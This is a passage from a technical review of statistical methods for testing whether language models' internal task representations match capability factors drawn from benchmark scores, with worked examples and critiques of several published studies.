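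The correlation between the two similarity matrices can be high just because both separate the same two broad groups of tasks. Suppose a set has ten translation tasks and ten word relations. In both matrices, pairs from the same group are 0.3 more similar on average than pairs from different groups, and the remaining variation is random and independent between the matrices, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Pearson correlation between the matrices is then about 0.69, even though they don't agree within either group. Computing the correlation separately within each group would reveal this.

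Spearman's correlation also favours crude predictors. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, simulated brain recordings with a known structure and found that two tables containing little more than category labels outscored the true structure. For tables with many ties, they recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, which is the number of pairs of entries that the two tables order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. This is the better measure for checking whether task vectors match the scores more closely than a table that records only shared format does.

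A low correlation is ambiguous too, because networks that compute the same function can have different similarity matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. When the function leaves the hidden layer largely unconstrained, RSA correlations fluctuate unpredictably as the weights drift, even between networks with the same function. The correlations are reliable only when further constraints force a unique similarity matrix. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a related problem in nonlinear networks, where symmetries in the inputs allow many equivalent codes with different matrices. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that RSA can also mislead when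 some features take up much more of a representation's variance than others.

Language models may have less of this freedom. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. Each vector is a model's average activation on stories about one concept minus its average on stories about the other. They then computed each vector's cosine similarity with the other 1,035 and correlated these similarities between models. The median Spearman correlation across three models was 0.987. Procedural concepts, which are closest to tasks, were among the least consistent, with a correlation of 0.896 for "working backward from the goal". All three models were given the same stories, so some of the agreement may come from the wording. The same calculation is still useful for task vectors because it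 shows which tasks cause a weak overall match.

### Comparing clusters

To find out whether vectors and scores sort tasks into the same families, one can cluster each matrix separately and compare the groupings. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of tasks in internal cluster $a$ and performance cluster $b$. The *adjusted Rand index* is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{a,b}\binom{n_{ab}}{2} - E}{\tfrac12(A+B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

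where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of task pairs that the internal and performance clusterings put together, and $E$ is the number that both would put together by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random groupings with the same cluster sizes.

Take eight tasks that both matrices divide into two clusters of four, and suppose that the groupings differ only because one task from each cluster has changed places. Six pairs are together in both groupings, $A = B = 12$, and $E = 144/28 \approx 5.14$, so

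$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{6-5.14}{12-5.14} \approx 0.125$$

The unadjusted Rand index, the share of task pairs on which the two groupings agree, is 0.57, which makes the match look much better than it is. Eight tasks can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and 17 of these give an adjusted index of at least 0.125.

This design's main weakness is that most clustering algorithms return groups whether or not any exist. Scherbakov's vectors have no obvious boundaries. In one model, the vector for warmth has cosines of 0.943, 0.887 and 0.850 with some of its nearest neighbours, and the values keep falling without a gap. With data like these, a small change in a few cosines can move several tasks to another cluster and sharply lower the index. The index also ignores which clusters are close to each other. It works best when tasks fall into clearly separated groups in both matrices, and when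 the clustering method and the number of clusters are chosen beforehand.

### Comparing configurations

Both structures also give each task a position in a few dimensions. The loadings $\Lambda$ provide $k$ coordinates per task, and so do the first $k$ principal components of the centred task vectors, here called $U$. Since both sets of axes are arbitrary, *Procrustes analysis* rotates one configuration to fit the other as closely as possible. After centring both and scaling each to a total squared length of 1, the remaining misfit is

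$$D = \min_{c,\,Q}\ \lVert \Lambda - c\,UQ\rVert^2 = 1 - \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)^2$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $c$ is a scale factor and $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $U^{\top}\Lambda$. $D$ is 0 when the two configurations have the same shape and approaches 1 when they are unrelated. It mostly reflects the dimensions along which the tasks are most spread out, so a match on a minor factor has little effect.

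*Principal angles* give every dimension equal weight. If the columns of $Q_U$ and $Q_\Lambda$ are orthonormal bases for the spaces spanned by $U$ and $\Lambda$, the angles $\theta_i$ satisfy

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\big(Q_U^{\top}Q_\Lambda\big)$$

and angles near zero mean that the two spaces share directions. Maimon and colleagues used principal angles to test the stability of their eight factors, treating 25 degrees or less as strong similarity. Leaving out any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, but fitting six or seven factors instead of eight gave angles of 43 to 60 degrees. The result can therefore depend more on the choice of $k$ than on the choice of tasks.

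A fixed threshold such as 25 degrees is unsafe when there are few tasks. The smallest angle between two random eight-dimensional spaces is typically about 45 degrees for 44 tasks but below 20 degrees for 20 tasks, so with 20 tasks, unrelated structures would pass the 25-degree threshold. With 12 tasks, two such spaces must share at least four dimensions, so four of the angles are exactly zero whatever the data. Two or three dimensions are safer for 20 tasks, and the observed angles should be compared with those from shuffled tasks.

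Maimon and colleagues also used Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two columns of loadings. This too can be high by chance. Two unrelated columns with a mean loading of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a congruence of about 0.98, because all their entries are positive and similar in size.

### Predicting a held-out task

The fourth design uses a task's vector to predict how it loads on the capability factors.

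1. Set aside task $t$ and fit the factor model to the others. This gives their loadings $\lambda_s$ and a matrix $\Theta$ of each model's factor scores.
2. Compute the cosine between the vector for $t$ and the vector for each known task.
3. Predict the loadings of $t$ as a weighted average, in which tasks with closer vectors count more:

$$\hat\lambda_t = \sum_{s\ne t} w_{ts}\,\lambda_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{e^{\cos(v_t,v_s)/h}}{\sum_{u\neq t} e^{\cos(v_t,v_u)/h}}$$

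4. Multiply by the factor scores to predict every model's score on $t$, and compare these predictions with the actual scores $b_t$.
5. Repeat for every task and calculate the improvement over a prediction that uses the average loadings $\bar\lambda_{-t}$ of the known tasks:

$$G = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert b_t - \Theta\hat\lambda_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert b_t - \Theta\bar\lambda_{-t}\rVert^2}$$

The number $h$ controls how quickly the weights fall off with distance. With $h = 0.2$ and two known tasks at cosines of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the known tasks have loadings of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), the predicted loadings are about (0.67, 0.33).

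Step 4 compares scores instead of loadings because each refit may rotate the factors, which changes the loadings but not the predicted scores. The comparison with average loadings is needed because, when one general factor dominates, the average loadings already predict most of the differences between models, so even a useless vector would seem to work well.

This design is the hardest to pass by accident. In the other three, the analyst sees both complete structures and can try different layers, heads and numbers of factors until they match. Here, the held-out task's scores are not used to predict its loadings, and the prediction has to get the sizes of the loadings right as well as their order. A coarse division into translation tasks and word relations can produce an RSA correlation of 0.69, but in this design it predicts only the average loadings of each group. Predictions from the vectors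 must also be more accurate than those averages to show that the vectors contain finer information.

The test loses this advantage if information leaks. If the set contains both open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the opposites task, holding out only one leaves the other as an obvious neighbour, so all formats of a relation should be held out together. The analyst must also choose $h$, the layer and the number of factors using only the known tasks. Information can also leak across models. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, developed cross-validation over both subjects and experimental conditions to prevent overfitting to either. The equivalent here is to estimate the loadings on some model families and test the predictions on others.

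Maimon and colleagues estimated a new task's eight factor loadings from the scores of 12 varied models, then used those loadings to predict the scores of the other 48 models. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation above 0.85 for tasks that their factors covered well. This is a demanding standard for task vectors, which could replace the 12 model runs in practice only if they predicted scores nearly as well.

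### Shuffling whole tasks

Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each task appears in 19 of them. One badly extracted vector therefore changes 19 cosines. For a correlation of 0.2, a standard test that treats the pairs as independent would give a p-value of about 0.006, which may be far too low.

The *Mantel test*, from a 1967 paper on clusters of cancer cases, shuffles tasks instead of pairs.

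1. Calculate the observed match between the two matrices.
2. Put the tasks of one matrix in a random order, moving each task's row and column together.
3. Calculate the match again, and repeat with $M$ random orders, for example 10,000.
4. If $m$ of the shuffled matches are at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{m+1}{M+1}$$

Moving rows and columns together keeps each task's similarities attached to the same task. The same shuffle works for clusters, configurations and held-out prediction.

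With few tasks, even a perfect match may not be significant. Suppose both matrices contain nothing but the same two blocks of three tasks. Six tasks have 720 possible orders, but 72 of them leave the blocks intact, so there are only

$$\frac12\binom{6}{3} = 10$$

distinct groupings. One of these is the observed grouping, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. With two blocks of four there are 35 groupings, and the minimum is about 0.029. Two blocks of five allow 126 groupings and a minimum of 0.008. Nili and colleagues require at least 20 items for this test in their software.

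Shuffling also assumes that the tasks are interchangeable if the two structures are unrelated. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) broke this assumption by simulating two independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map, both measured at the same 50 places. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result in 5% of such cases. With the smoothest variables, the Mantel tests did so in 25% to 40% of cases, and in up to 55% with 200 places.

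Places that are close together have similar values on both variables, so the same pairs have small distances in both matrices. Shuffling one variable removes its smoothness across space. Correlations computed after shuffling therefore vary less than correlations between two independent variables that are both smooth, which makes a correlation of a size common by chance look unusually large.

The partial Mantel test, which is meant to remove the influence of a third matrix such as geographical distance, had nearly the same bias. It worked when each variable had only a straight-line trend across the map, but regression on distance left most of the more complex variation in place. Guillot and Rousset also found the problem under realistic conditions, with an error rate of 27.5% when they used elevations and locations from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon.

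Shared effects of format, language and difficulty can make two task matrices match even if they share no content. For example, if both matrices separate multiple-choice from open-ended tasks, shuffling the tasks freely breaks up this division and makes the match look surprising. When every relation appears in every format, one can instead shuffle the relations and move all the formats of each relation together, which still allows 5,040 orders for seven relations. Difficulty varies continuously, so it needs a different check. One can simulate pairs of matrices that both depend on difficulty but are otherwise independent, then count how often the planned test finds a match.

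### The ceiling set by noise

Noise limits the match between two matrices just as it limits the correlation between scores on two tasks. If $q_I$ and $q_P$ are the reliabilities of the internal and performance similarity matrices, the largest correlation to expect is approximately

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{q_I\,q_P}$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, it is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. An observed match of 0.5 would then be about 79% of the maximum.

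Splitting the data gives estimates of both reliabilities. For the internal matrix, this is the split-half check on the prompts. For the performance matrix, one divides the models into two halves, keeping families together, and gives each half different questions. If the two matrices built from the halves correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the matrix built from all the data:

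$$q = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Split-half correlations of 0.67 and 0.33, once corrected, give the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 used above. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* averages the estimate over 100 random splits and uses the square root of the corrected figure as its ceiling. The square root is appropriate when only one of the two matrices is noisy.

If the vectors come from several models, there is also a limit to how well a single performance matrix can match all of them. Nili and colleagues estimate the equivalent limit for brain recordings from several people. They get an upper bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of all the matrices, because that average includes the person's own matrix. They get a lower bound by leaving that matrix out of the average.

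The ceiling helps to interpret a weak match. A correlation of 0.2 is strong evidence of a difference if the ceiling is 0.9, but weak evidence if it is 0.3. The structure that remains after removing the general factor is usually less reliable, so the ceiling has to be recalculated. The effects of format are also reliable, so a high ceiling does not make a match meaningful.

### The text-similarity baseline

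Tasks with similar wording may have similar task vectors and similar scores, and one can measure similarity in wording without looking inside a language model or scoring any models. Any claim about task vectors therefore requires them to outperform a baseline built from the task texts. An embedding model maps texts with related meanings to nearby vectors. Comparing the embeddings of the tasks' prompts gives one text similarity matrix, and comparing the embeddings of short task descriptions gives another.

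Two networks that have learned nothing can appear similar just because of the inputs they are given. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration in which two random networks had a higher RSA score than two networks trained for the same task. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects for the similarity of the inputs. With this correction, the similarity between two random image networks was 0.43, well below that between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

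In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) used text similarity to predict performance. They mapped 78 mathematical capabilities, such as factoring expressions, with an OpenAI embedding model, then estimated a model's score on one capability from its scores on others nearby on the map. They report that capabilities from the same area of mathematics cluster together, but the text they embedded included the name of the area, so some of this clustering came from the shared names.

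Scherbakov and colleagues gave the stories in each pair the same characters and setting, yet word counts alone distinguished the two sides with a median score of 0.986 across concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they replaced 60 of the most distinctive words in ten concept pairs, eight of the new vectors still had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, so the vectors did not depend only on those words. The same replacement test would suit task vectors from tasks that share an answer vocabulary.

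*Partial correlation* estimates how much of the match remains after removing the influence of text similarity. If $r_{IP}$ is the correlation between the internal and performance matrices, and $r_{IT}$ and $r_{PT}$ are their correlations with the text matrix, then

$$r_{IP\cdot T} = \frac{r_{IP} - r_{IT}\,r_{PT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IT}^2)(1-r_{PT}^2)}}$$

Suppose the raw match is 0.5, and text similarity correlates at 0.6 with the internal matrix and 0.7 with the performance matrix. Then

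$$r_{IP\cdot T} = \frac{0.5 - 0.6\times 0.7}{\sqrt{0.64\times 0.51}} = \frac{0.08}{0.571} \approx 0.14$$

Controlling for text similarity removes most of the apparent agreement, and text similarity matches the scores better than the vectors do. The remaining partial correlation of 0.14 may still be too high. If the text matrix measures the true similarity of the texts with a reliability of only 0.8, correcting for this raises its correlations with the other two matrices to 0.67 and 0.78 and lowers the partial correlation to about −0.05.

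A low partial correlation means that the vectors reveal little about performance that one couldn't learn by reading the tasks. It doesn't mean that the vectors fail to represent the content of the tasks, because the text embedding may represent the same content. To include format and difficulty in the same calculation, one can regress the ranks on several matrices at once.

The partial Mantel test is the usual significance test for a partial correlation, but it has the problems that Guillot and Rousset found. Shuffling is also the wrong way to test whether vectors match the scores better than text does. Nili and colleagues explain that it simulates unrelated matrices, whereas the relevant null hypothesis is that both predictors match equally well. They recommend comparing the predictors within each subject (here, each model that supplies vectors) if there are at least 12 subjects. With fewer,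 one can use a *bootstrap*, which resamples the tasks with replacement and recalculates the difference between the predictors each time, leaving out pairs made of two copies of the same task. They warn that simple bootstrap tests are slightly optimistic.

A more direct comparison is to predict the factor loadings of held-out tasks, first from text similarity alone and then from text similarity and task vectors together, and check whether adding the vectors reduces the error.

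### A complete protocol

The steps below are for a study whose main question is whether task vectors contain information about capability factors beyond what is in the task texts. The numerical thresholds are judgements that researchers could reasonably change before starting the study.

1. **Write down the choices.** Fix the tasks, the prompts, the layer or set of heads, the centring method, the score transformation, the number of factors and the method for removing the general factor. Also fix the main statistic, the covariates, the shuffling scheme and the rules for excluding tasks. Use a separate set of pilot tasks for any tuning.
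2. **Build the task set.** Use at least 20 relations, each in two or more formats, with a similar range of difficulty in each format.
3. **Extract the vectors.** Use several models from different families, ideally 12 or more, and exclude tasks that fail the injection test. List the exclusions.
4. **Score the models.** Use a varied sample with known families, and exclude tasks on which nearly all models reach the ceiling.
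5. **Estimate the noise ceiling before looking at the match.** If it is below about 0.5, collect more data or treat the study as exploratory.
6. **Build the comparison matrices** for text similarity, format and difficulty.
7. **Run the main RSA test.** Remove the general factor, use only pairs that differ in both relation and format, and shuffle whole relations 10,000 times.
8. **Calculate the partial correlation** given text similarity and difficulty, with a bootstrap interval over relations.
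9. **Predict held-out relations.** Compare the vectors with the average loadings, with text similarity, and with loadings estimated from 12 pilot models.
10. **Run the secondary tests.** Report the adjusted Rand index and the Procrustes misfit for the numbers of clusters and dimensions chosen in step 1.
11. **Repeat the analysis** with vectors from each model, with halves of the model families and with a few neighbouring layers or head counts. Report every version.

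The hypothesis that the two structures agree fails if the correlation in step 7 is no higher than shuffling would produce and its bootstrap interval lies entirely below half the noise ceiling. If the first condition holds but the interval extends above half the noise ceiling, the study is inconclusive because the structures could still match substantially.

The stronger claim, that task vectors add information beyond the task texts, requires that adding the vectors to the text embedding improves held-out predictions. The claim fails if a study precise enough to detect a useful improvement finds none, even if the raw correlation is high and significant. It also fails if the improvement appears for only one model or one layer, since a property of capability factors should not depend on which competent model supplies the vectors.

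## What published comparisons have found

The closest published studies all use an internal measure other than activation task vectors, and several also use something other than correlations between benchmark scores.

### Features that two benchmarks share

*Qwen-Scope*, the closest study, compares benchmarks by their sparse autoencoder features. Single numbers in a model's activation rarely have a clear meaning, so a sparse autoencoder approximates the activation $h$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

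$$h \approx b + \sum_{j} z_j\,d_j$$

and sets all but the $k$ largest weights $z_j$ to zero. Each direction $d_j$ is a *feature*. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* hold roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 are active at a time. Some features are easy to interpret. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, a Chinese-language feature was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

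The comparison of benchmarks takes three steps.

1. For every question in a benchmark, record which features are active at the last token.
2. Combine these sets over all the questions. The result is the benchmark's footprint, $F(D)$.
3. For two benchmarks, divide the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint:

$$\text{overlap}_{\min}(D_1,D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{\min(|F(D_1)|,\,|F(D_2)|)}$$

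The features that GSM8K shares with MATH, a set of competition problems, make up 63% of GSM8K's features but only 10% of MATH's. MATH therefore has about six times as many features as GSM8K, and the overlap by this formula is 0.63.

The performance measure is the Pearson correlation between two benchmarks' scores across models. The 28 pairs imply eight benchmarks, which appear to be GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA for mathematics; MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA for knowledge; and EvalPlus, MBPP and MultiPL-E for coding. Across the pairs, overlap correlated with the performance measure at 0.684 (Pearson) and 0.607 (Spearman).

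*Qwen-Scope* then controls for general ability by replacing each score correlation with a partial correlation given MMLU. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 with each other and with MMLU. Their partial correlation is $(0.90-0.81)/0.19 \approx 0.47$. If they correlated at only 0.84 with each other, it would be 0.16. The control therefore spreads out correlations that were all high, and the agreement with feature overlap rose to 0.755 (Pearson) and 0.713 (Spearman). However, MMLU is an imperfect stand-in for a general factor because it is a test of knowledge, so the control probably also removes some of what the two knowledge benchmarks have in common.

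*Qwen-Scope* doesn't name the models that supplied the scores for the 28 pairs. For a related test, it used 26 pre-trained checkpoints that differed in training steps and training data mixture. It attributes the general factor to models improving on everything as they train longer, which suggests that the scores came from the same checkpoints. If so, the sample is much narrower than a public leaderboard. A checkpoint trained on more code probably does better on all three coding benchmarks, so the correlations may mainly reflect one developer's choices of training data.

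*Qwen-Scope* reports no significance test for the agreement. Treating the 28 benchmark pairs as independent would give a p-value below 0.0001, but they aren't independent, because each benchmark appears in seven of them. A permutation test that shuffles the benchmark labels would be easy to run, since eight benchmarks have only 40,320 orders. However, if both measures divide the benchmarks into two blocks of four, even a perfect match can't give a p-value below about 0.029.

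The agreement may also reflect little more than subject matter. Seven of the 28 pairs are within one subject: three in mathematics, three in coding and one in knowledge. If those seven ranked above the other 21 in both tables, and the order was otherwise random, the Spearman correlation would average 0.56, only slightly below the reported 0.607. The controlled figure of 0.713 leaves more room for finer agreement, but detecting it would require analysing the within-subject and between-subject pairs separately.

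Footprint size is another possible cause, since it could raise both overlap and score correlations. If a large benchmark activates 40% of the dictionary, it will cover about 40% of any random set of features, so pairs that include a large benchmark tend to have high overlap. Large benchmarks also have more reliable scores, which raises their correlations. Recording features only at the last token may add a format effect, since benchmarks whose prompts end the same way probably activate some of the same features there.

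The related test with the 26 checkpoints examined 17 benchmarks individually. A feature-based measure of how repetitive a benchmark's questions are had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with how well small random subsets of those questions preserved the ranking of the models. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so some of the correlation may be due to size, although GSM8K scored higher than the larger MMLU-Redux on both. The result supports the idea that these features capture something relevant to scores, but the test didn't examine similarity between benchmarks.

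### Text similarity and perplexity

*Qwen-Scope* does not check whether the wording of the questions would have predicted the score correlations equally well. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) computed both text similarity and score correlations on a far larger set of 89 benchmarks (3,916 pairs) and 32 models. To measure text similarity, they embedded random samples of equal size from two benchmarks' questions, took the cosine, and averaged over 1,000 draws.

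Neither text similarity nor score correlation separated the benchmarks well. Text similarities fell in a narrow middle range, and score correlations were high for almost all pairs, as one would expect with a strong general factor. Score correlations were also higher between benchmarks that belonged to the same family or used the same question format.

Wu and colleagues then introduced a third measure based on perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. They reasoned that a model's perplexity is lower on text similar to its training data.

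1. Measure every model's perplexity on about 8.45 billion tokens of ordinary text, such as news, papers and code.
2. For each benchmark, keep roughly the 1% of tokens whose perplexities are most strongly related to the models' scores.
3. Select a small set of these tokens by stepwise regression. This set is the benchmark's *signature*.
4. For two benchmarks, average each model's standardized perplexity over each signature, and correlate the two lists of averages across models.

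Signature overlap varied more between pairs of benchmarks than the other two measures did. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks overlapped substantially, benchmarks about culture and the humanities had little in common, and coding benchmarks overlapped least with other groups. Some benchmarks meant to test logic had signatures similar to those of instruction-following benchmarks.

The signatures are built from the benchmark scores, which weakens the comparison with capability factors. They are also selected from a very large number of tokens relative to the number of models. If the 8.45 billion tokens were independent noise, the best of them would still correlate above 0.8 with the scores of 32 models. Real tokens are far from independent, which makes the problem smaller, but the method still partly guarantees that signatures and scores agree. Perplexity also measures output and is compared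 across models, so it provides little evidence of how any one model represents a task.

### Perpendicular directions and correlated scores

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, studied what they call a readout subspace, the few directions inside a model along which a linear classifier can tell a right answer from a wrong one. They extracted one for each of 50 models on each of three benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AGIEval (questions from exams written for people). They then compared the subspaces with a similarity measure that doesn't depend on how a model's axes are arranged, so it also works between different models.

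Within a benchmark, the similarity between different models' subspaces reached 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular, although those for benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat.

Scores on two benchmarks can be strongly correlated across models even if the directions that separate right from wrong answers within each model are perpendicular. Suppose that model $m$ separates right from wrong answers on benchmark $i$ by a distance $s_{im}$ along a direction $u_i$, and that a larger separation means a higher score. The correlation between the scores on $i$ and $j$ then depends on how $s_{im}$ and $s_{jm}$ vary across models, not on the angle between $u_i$ and $u_j$. For example, three models with separations of 1, 2 and 3 along both of two perpendicular directions would have perfectly correlated scores.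 More training could increase the separation on every benchmark at once and so produce a general factor without any shared direction.

It is also possible that the directions do share something, but too little to see in a single pair. Suppose each benchmark's direction consists of a part common to a capability, with a fraction $s$ of the squared length, and a part specific to the benchmark. Two such directions have a cosine of $s$. If one instead averages the directions from $m$ benchmarks and compares the result with the average from $m$ others, the cosine is

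$$\frac{ms}{1+(m-1)s}$$

With $s = 0.1$, this gives 0.10 for single benchmarks, 0.25 for sets of three and 0.53 for sets of ten.

*RepBench* (2026) builds directions for capabilities from several benchmarks and tests them on others. One experiment used 16 capabilities with at least six benchmarks each. In all 12 models, the directions identified the right capability more often when they were built from more benchmarks. With three benchmarks to build each direction and three to test it, they did so about 34% of the time, 5.4 times as often as chance. Directions built from different benchmarks for the same capability therefore seem to have a common part, but much of each single direction is specific to its benchmark.

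Two other results are also evidence against complete separation. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used 50 science questions from ARC-Challenge to calibrate directions that separate right from wrong answers. These directions worked better on MMLU's high-school biology and world history questions than directions calibrated on MMLU's own validation questions. The validation sets are small, so the directions calibrated on them were probably noisy, but the ARC-Challenge directions could hardly have worked at all if they were perpendicular to what MMLU requires. *DecodeShare* (2026) pooled activations from many tasks and found that a few tasks were enough to recover most of the subspace obtained from all of them. But the number of dimensions kept growing as tasks were added, which suggests a shared core with extra directions for particular tasks.

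The readout subspaces for the three exams were nearly perpendicular, but their task vectors may not be. A readout subspace concerns whether an answer is right, while a function vector concerns what the model should do and depends heavily on format. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across formats. The two measures could therefore give quite different internal similarity matrices. Three benchmarks are too few to test either measure against score correlations, because their three pairs can be ordered in only six ways.

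### Abilities defined in advance

Two studies start with a list of human abilities and look for them inside the model. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tests how much ten benchmarks depend on each of ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, spatial reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge.

1. Generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability with a language model. Experts who saw a sample picked the intended ability 92% of the time.
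2. For each ability, score every parameter $\theta_j$ by $\left|\theta_j\,\partial L/\partial\theta_j\right|$, which estimates how much the loss $L$ on those questions would change if the parameter were removed.
3. Set the top 1.024% of the parameters in the feed-forward layers to zero.
4. Measure how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappears on each benchmark:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

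In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly every benchmark depended on several abilities, and often not mainly on the obvious one. Removing the parameters for quantitative reasoning had an impact of 0.060 on GSM8K, a math benchmark, while removing those for long-term knowledge had an impact of 0.091. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, depended most on understanding relationships between entities (an impact of 0.33).

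The ten impacts for a benchmark resemble a row of factor loadings, but Kim and colleagues did not compare them with score correlations. Their published figures allow a rough comparison. Across the ten abilities, the profiles of HumanEval and MBPP correlate at 0.56, as one might expect for two coding benchmarks. The profiles of MBPP and GSM8K correlate at −0.47, even though Ruan and colleagues found a component in benchmark scores that emphasized mathematics and programming together.

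That mismatch is weak evidence because the profiles are noisy. All ten impacts on MBPP lie between 0.09 and 0.13. The published numbers are also not fully consistent. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.179 to 0.120 when the parameters for contextual recall were removed. The formula gives an impact of 0.33 for that drop, but the table of impacts lists 0.088.

Kim and colleagues also report that the profiles agree across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with a mean similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare this with a reference line at 0.5, which is not the level expected by chance. By their formula, two unrelated profiles with ten values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.85, so the 0.64 is no evidence that the profiles replicate.

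Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used a more indirect method to study Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three models of the Llama family. They linked cognitive skills to datasets that require them, and used pruning to link those datasets to the parts of the model (modules) that matter for performance on them. Combining these links gives a network in which two skills are close if they rely on the same modules. They then used an algorithm to divide this network into communities.

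The communities did not match the predefined cognitive functions, such as memory, executive function and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index did not improve under any method or degree of pruning. Groups of modules had distinct mixtures of skills, but these seem to have limited practical importance. Fine-tuning only the modules associated with a set of skills changed the parameters most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning an equal number of random modules. Fine-tuning all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

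Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as a difference between language models and the human brain. The result doesn't settle whether internal communities match capability factors, however, because the categories come from research on humans and were not fitted to the scores of language models. Scores may not follow such categories either. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four human abilities, but these did not fit their 591 models. Internal communities and capability factors could therefore both differ from the human categories and still agree with each other.

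### Transfer between games

Besides correlating scores, researchers can measure how alike two tasks are in performance by transfer, which is how much training on one task improves performance on the other. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) compared transfer with weight-space task vectors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B separately on 15 tasks, each a role in one of nine games, such as giving the clues in Taboo. They then tested every fine-tuned model on every task.

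Besides cosines, they compared the main directions of change in each weight matrix. For each task, they took the five strongest directions, with orthonormal basis $V_i$, and calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac15\,\lVert V_i^{\top}V_j\rVert_F^2$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.406 for two roles in the same game and 0.239 for roles in different games. Same-game pairs had the higher average at all 96 places in the network where they measured it.

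Both values are far above the 0.0015 expected by chance, so even unrelated games changed the model in partly similar ways, perhaps because all the training data were dialogue transcripts. The cosines were much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.13 for the pairs that Momentè and colleagues list. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that the cosines between fine-tuned variants of Llama and Qwen models were concentrated near zero.

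The overlaps identified the game but did not predict transfer.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Effect of training on the first | Effect of training on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing someone to draw a grid, comparing two grids | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
| Giving clues in Taboo, guessing in Taboo | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |
| Instructing someone to draw a grid, describing a grid | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |

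Transfer effects are given as changes in the other task's score, in points out of 100. Two pairs with high overlap had opposite results, and in the third, transfer was positive in one direction and negative in the other. A symmetric measure can't represent a difference between directions, so it would be fairer to average the two directions before testing. Across the five pairs that Momentè and colleagues list, the correlation between this average and overlap is only 0.07.

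Five selected pairs out of 105 are weak evidence, and the effects are uncertain because each task had only about 20 test games. If each game is either won or lost, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, as large as many of the effects. Correlating overlap with average transfer over all 105 pairs, using more test games, would be more informative. Even then, transfer could differ from score correlations, because two tasks may depend on the same ability across models while fine-tuning on one teaches habits that hurt the other.

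### The same design with psychological questionnaires

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) comes closest to the statistical design of this comparison, though it deals with psychological traits rather than capabilities. It compares directions inside models with correlations between traits in humans. The human data came from 272 Taiwanese students who had answered seven questionnaires covering 16 subscales, such as neuroticism, loneliness and positive affect. The students correspond to the benchmarked models, and the subscales to the tasks.

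For each subscale, Hsu and colleagues prompted a model with complete sets of answers. They gave that subscale's items either the highest or the lowest response and randomized all other answers. They used the difference in average activation between the two conditions as the direction for the trait. They then compared the cosines between the 16 directions with the human correlations over all 120 pairs, using a Mantel test with 10,000 shuffles.

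The match reached 0.66 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, 0.42 in the version with 7 billion, and 0.37 in the instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion. In seven base models it was at most 0.14. Controlling for the text similarity of the questionnaire items, a kind of control the benchmark studies lack, changed the match by less than 0.03 in every model, so similar wording did not explain it.

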